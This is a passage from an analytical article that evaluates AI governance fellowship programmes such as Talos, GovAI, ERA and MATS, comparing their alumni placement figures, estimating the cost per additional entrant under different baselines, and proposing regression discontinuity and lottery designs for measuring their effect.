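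| Programme | Think tanks and other non-profits | Government and international bodies | Companies | Universities | Further fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | Centre for European Policy Studies, RAND Europe | EU AI Office, AI Security Institute, OECD, national parliaments | None named | None named | None named |
| GovAI | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum | AI Security Institute, US Senate | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Graduate study, without names | Temporary roles, without names |
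| ERA | RAND, GovAI, Institute for Law and AI and others | AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | Conjecture | Harvard, Mila | None named |
| Pivotal | GovAI, IAPS, SaferAI | AI Security Institute | Google DeepMind | Doctoral programmes | MATS, Anthropic's fellowship |

All four programmes give prominence to think tanks and government in their accounts of where alumni work. Only ERA lists individuals. Its selection of 27 people has 12 at policy think tanks or advocacy groups, five at technical AI safety groups, four at government institutes and two at universities. Two more work for organisations that fund or host AI safety work, one is at a magazine and one at a start-up programme. The list shows nobody at a large AI company, though Claire Dennis has since moved to Microsoft.

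Talos Network's list of where its alumni went includes no companies. This may be because few fellows join them, or because the list appears in an appeal for money to fund placements in European governments, and donors to that cause want to read about parliaments and the AI Office. The list also leaves out further fellowships, although nearly a fifth of the Talos fellows in Clay's data did one.

GovAI is more open about alumni who join companies, and also says what became of those who didn't settle in AI governance. Its industry examples include Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up. Whether a job at one of these companies is a good result depends on the job and on the reader's view of the companies. Some people in the field would count a policy post at Anthropic among the best outcomes of a fellowship, and others would count it as a loss.

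### Talos's 70% and GovAI's 60%

Talos Network's figure for alumni in relevant work is ten points higher than GovAI's, but the difference may come entirely from how they count.

GovAI counts only longer-term roles in AI governance, while Talos Network counts any role that directly contributes to advanced AI policy and safety and doesn't say whether it has to be permanent. The 40% of GovAI alumni not counted include people in temporary posts and people in other kinds of AI safety work. If a quarter of them met Talos's looser definition, GovAI's share would also be 70%.

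GovAI also checks where all its fellows are one year after they finish. Talos counts moves between 2022 and 2025, so its earliest fellows had about three years to find a relevant job and its latest had a few months. Compared with a one-year check, the longer period raises Talos's figure and the shorter one lowers it.

Neither organisation accounts for all its alumni. Talos Network counts 58 successes out of 83 people, but its alumni network has more than 83 members. GovAI doesn't say how many alumni its 60% is based on, or how many it could trace. If it had lost touch with a fifth of its alumni and none of them worked in AI governance, the share would fall from 60% to 48%.

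Even with identical methods, a ten-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance, which can move the result for a group of 83 by about ten points in either direction.

So the figures can't show which fellowship is better for a career. They do suggest that more than half of the alumni of both programmes found relevant work, at least among those the programmes could trace. A fair comparison would include everyone who started, record what they were doing twelve months after finishing, and list permanent jobs, temporary jobs and further fellowships separately. GovAI's new alumni database should make this possible for its fellows.

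### Would they have got there anyway?

If a Talos fellow finishes a placement and joins a Brussels think tank as an AI policy analyst, Talos can fairly count this as a success, but the programme may not have added anyone to the field. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), it has done so only if the fellow would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good.

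Programmes choose people who are likely to succeed, which complicates the first condition. Talos accepts about one applicant in fifty. Many people who can pass that selection would have applied for AI policy jobs anyway, and some would have got them. Alumni success is therefore weaker evidence of good training when a programme is better at picking future analysts.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, cites MATS, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that such motivated people are the most likely to have found their own way into the field. She has a point, but willingness to work unpaid for ten weeks doesn't show that someone could get a job.

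The second condition concerns the candidate who lost. If the think tank had two equally good finalists, the fellow took a job the other would have filled, and European AI policy has the same number of analysts as before. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* likewise argues that career changes in general do less good when many strong people want the same job. Competition among juniors is probably severe. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. The employers Teichman interviewed were already turning promising juniors away.

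Displacement is rarely total, however. The losing finalist may take another job in AI policy, and whoever loses that job may take a third. The field still grows by one person if the chain ends with someone filling a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if someone along the way gives up and leaves the field. Employers want more EU citizens who know about AI, so a Talos fellow in Brussels probably displaces fewer people than a junior researcher in London does.

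Readers of the audit thought it judged the programmes too narrowly. A fellowship can get people into jobs sooner, or steer them towards jobs where they do more good. It can also introduce people who then start an organisation and hire others, as some Talos alumni have done. It saves employers time, because an applicant who has passed a demanding selection process needs less checking. Thomas-Walters agreed that this screening was a real service, even if a programme brought nobody new into the field.

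### The cost of one additional entrant

A simple formula shows how much the first condition matters:

**Cost per additional entrant = cost ÷ (fellows × (share in relevant jobs − share who would have been there anyway))**

Talos Network reports a 2026 budget of €2.5 million, about 50 fellows a year, and 70% of alumni in relevant roles. At that rate, about 35 of each year's 50 fellows would go on to relevant jobs. It is unknown how many of them would have done so without Talos, a number evaluators call the baseline.

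| Baseline | Additional entrants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | About €71,000 |
| 20% | 25 | €100,000 |
| 50% | 10 | €250,000 |
| 60% | 5 | €500,000 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Talos achieves. The budget also pays for the senior programme, and the 70% comes from earlier cohorts. Part of the money buys months of work at host organisations, which has some value whatever the fellows do next.

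The cost per additional entrant becomes very sensitive to the baseline as the baseline approaches 70%. Raising the baseline from 20% to 30% adds €25,000 to that cost, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds €250,000. A small error in the success rate matters just as much. If the true rate were 58% and the baseline 50%, there would be only four additional entrants, at €625,000 each.

Displacement raises the cost further. With a baseline of 50%, if half of the ten additional entrants took jobs from equally good people who then left the field, the net gain would be five people, at €500,000 each.

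The formula ignores how much sooner fellows enter the field, which works in the other direction. At the same baseline, 25 of the 35 successful fellows would have reached the field anyway. If Talos got each of them there a year sooner, it would add 25 years of work. The whole budget divided by those 25 years is €100,000 per year of work, with no value assigned to the ten additional entrants. For comparison, the Centre for Future Generations spends about €110,000 a year on each full-time post. A donor who believes the next few years matter most could reasonably pay this much for an earlier start, but one who wants a larger field in 2040 would care more about the ten additional entrants.

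Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, defended the programme in a reply to Thomas-Walters, writing that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find those who would never have got there otherwise.

### What is known about the baseline

There is very little direct evidence of the fellowships' effects. Thomas-Walters checked what 17 AI safety training programmes had published about their results, including Talos, ERA and MATS but not GovAI or Pivotal. None had published results for a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main figures, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to include a comparison group next time.

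Most of the available evidence is people's own opinion of what influenced them. The largest example is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which asked people for the four main influences on their careers. Asya lists several reasons for caution. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of training, and people who knew Coefficient Giving was asking may have been more inclined to mention its grantees. The answers also mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. And a fellowship can be one of someone's four main influences without having been necessary to their career.

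In individual accounts, fellows more often describe a faster start than a change of direction. Julian Hazell, a former GovAI fellow who now works at Coefficient Giving, told Asya that he would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that the fellowship and a career grant made him useful much sooner. ERA publishes twelve testimonials about its fellowship, presumably among the most favourable it has. Only one person says they would very probably not be in their current job without ERA. Three others describe acceleration, a faster path or years of growth in a few months.

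MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It recommends treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect, because alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can add to what the field is able to do, whereas a stronger CV or a good reference mainly helps one applicant displace another.

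Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's effect in detail several times without publishing the results, and he expects it did the same for its other large grantees. Publishing even a summary would help smaller donors, who currently have to trust the judgement of a funder that has already put millions into these programmes. Coefficient Giving has noticed that careers programmes applying for its money monitor their results in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

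For Talos, a baseline of 20% looks too low, because its fellows are well qualified and already interested in AI policy, and the AI Office has been recruiting. But many newcomers lack contacts in Brussels, and a think tank without money for a junior post can't hire them however good they are. A baseline of 30% to 60% seems plausible, which would mean each additional entrant costs between about €125,000 and €500,000.

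### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

The programmes could narrow this range using records they already have. Thomas-Walters proposes a method called regression discontinuity, which compares people who just got in with people who just missed out. The reasoning is that applicants near the cut-off are nearly equal in ability, so a clear difference in their later careers is probably due to the fellowship. For a past cohort, it would work roughly like this:

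1. The programme takes the scores it used to rank applicants and finds the score that separated those it accepted from those it rejected.
2. Before looking at anyone's career, it decides what counts as success, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
3. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up each person's job on LinkedIn or an employer's website.
4. An analyst plots success against score and checks whether it jumps at the cut-off. A smooth rise means that better applicants do better anyway. A sudden jump is the effect of the fellowship.

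Applicants near the admissions cutoff are probably alike. At MATS, everything in the application together explained only a small part of mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who looked back at early impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main obstacle is small numbers. Suppose 21 of the 30 people just above the cut-off had relevant jobs, compared with 15 of the 30 just below it. The apparent effect would be 20 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to more than 40. Even a simple comparison would need roughly 90 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point effect. Talos had about 20 fellows in its spring 2025 cohort, and only some of them were near the cut-off, so it would have to combine many cohorts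 or, better, pool its data with the other programmes. MATS could contribute a lot because its cohorts are large and its summer 2026 waiting list alone held dozens of people.

Even with pooling, someone who narrowly misses a place at Talos may get one at GovAI or ERA a few months later, so the study would measure what Talos adds when other fellowships are available. That would help a donor choose between them but provide little evidence about whether fellowships work in general. Programmes also don't always follow their scores. Mentors at MATS and Pivotal choose the people they want, and a programme may pass over a high scorer after a poor interview. ERA's 2023 round would be easier to study because it used weighted scores and rejected 49 interviewees.

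Rejection can change people too. Yale EA, a student group that runs its own fellowship, suspected that people it had turned down were less likely to want to get involved afterwards. If a rejection from Talos puts off someone who might otherwise have kept trying to get into AI policy, comparing fellows with rejected applicants will make the fellowship look more effective than it is.

One reader raised a different objection, that most of a programme's value may come from one or two exceptional fellows who were never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that those people were also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepts that the method measures the effect of adding a few more places, not the average effect on all fellows. The effect of adding places is more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 60 fellows or 70.

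Privacy law is a smaller obstacle. Applicants gave their details for admissions decisions, so Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for fresh consent or formally documenting a legitimate reason to use the data. Future application forms could include a consent box.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. A programme with 20 places could pick its 30 strongest applicants and fill the places by drawing names. Kidd objected that this would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and want to choose their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years before much more powerful AI. His objection is strongest for MATS, where mentors are scarce. It doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change how a programme runs. MATS seems to accept the need for better evidence, since it advertised in the autumn for an analyst to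 track fellows' careers and test what effect the programme has.

None of these designs measures displacement, because they follow applicants rather than jobs. Thomas-Walters notes that measuring it requires asking employers. When a host hires a Talos fellow, Talos Network could ask the host who else was on the shortlist and what it would have done if the fellow had not applied. There are only a dozen or so regular hosts, so this would take a few phone calls a year.
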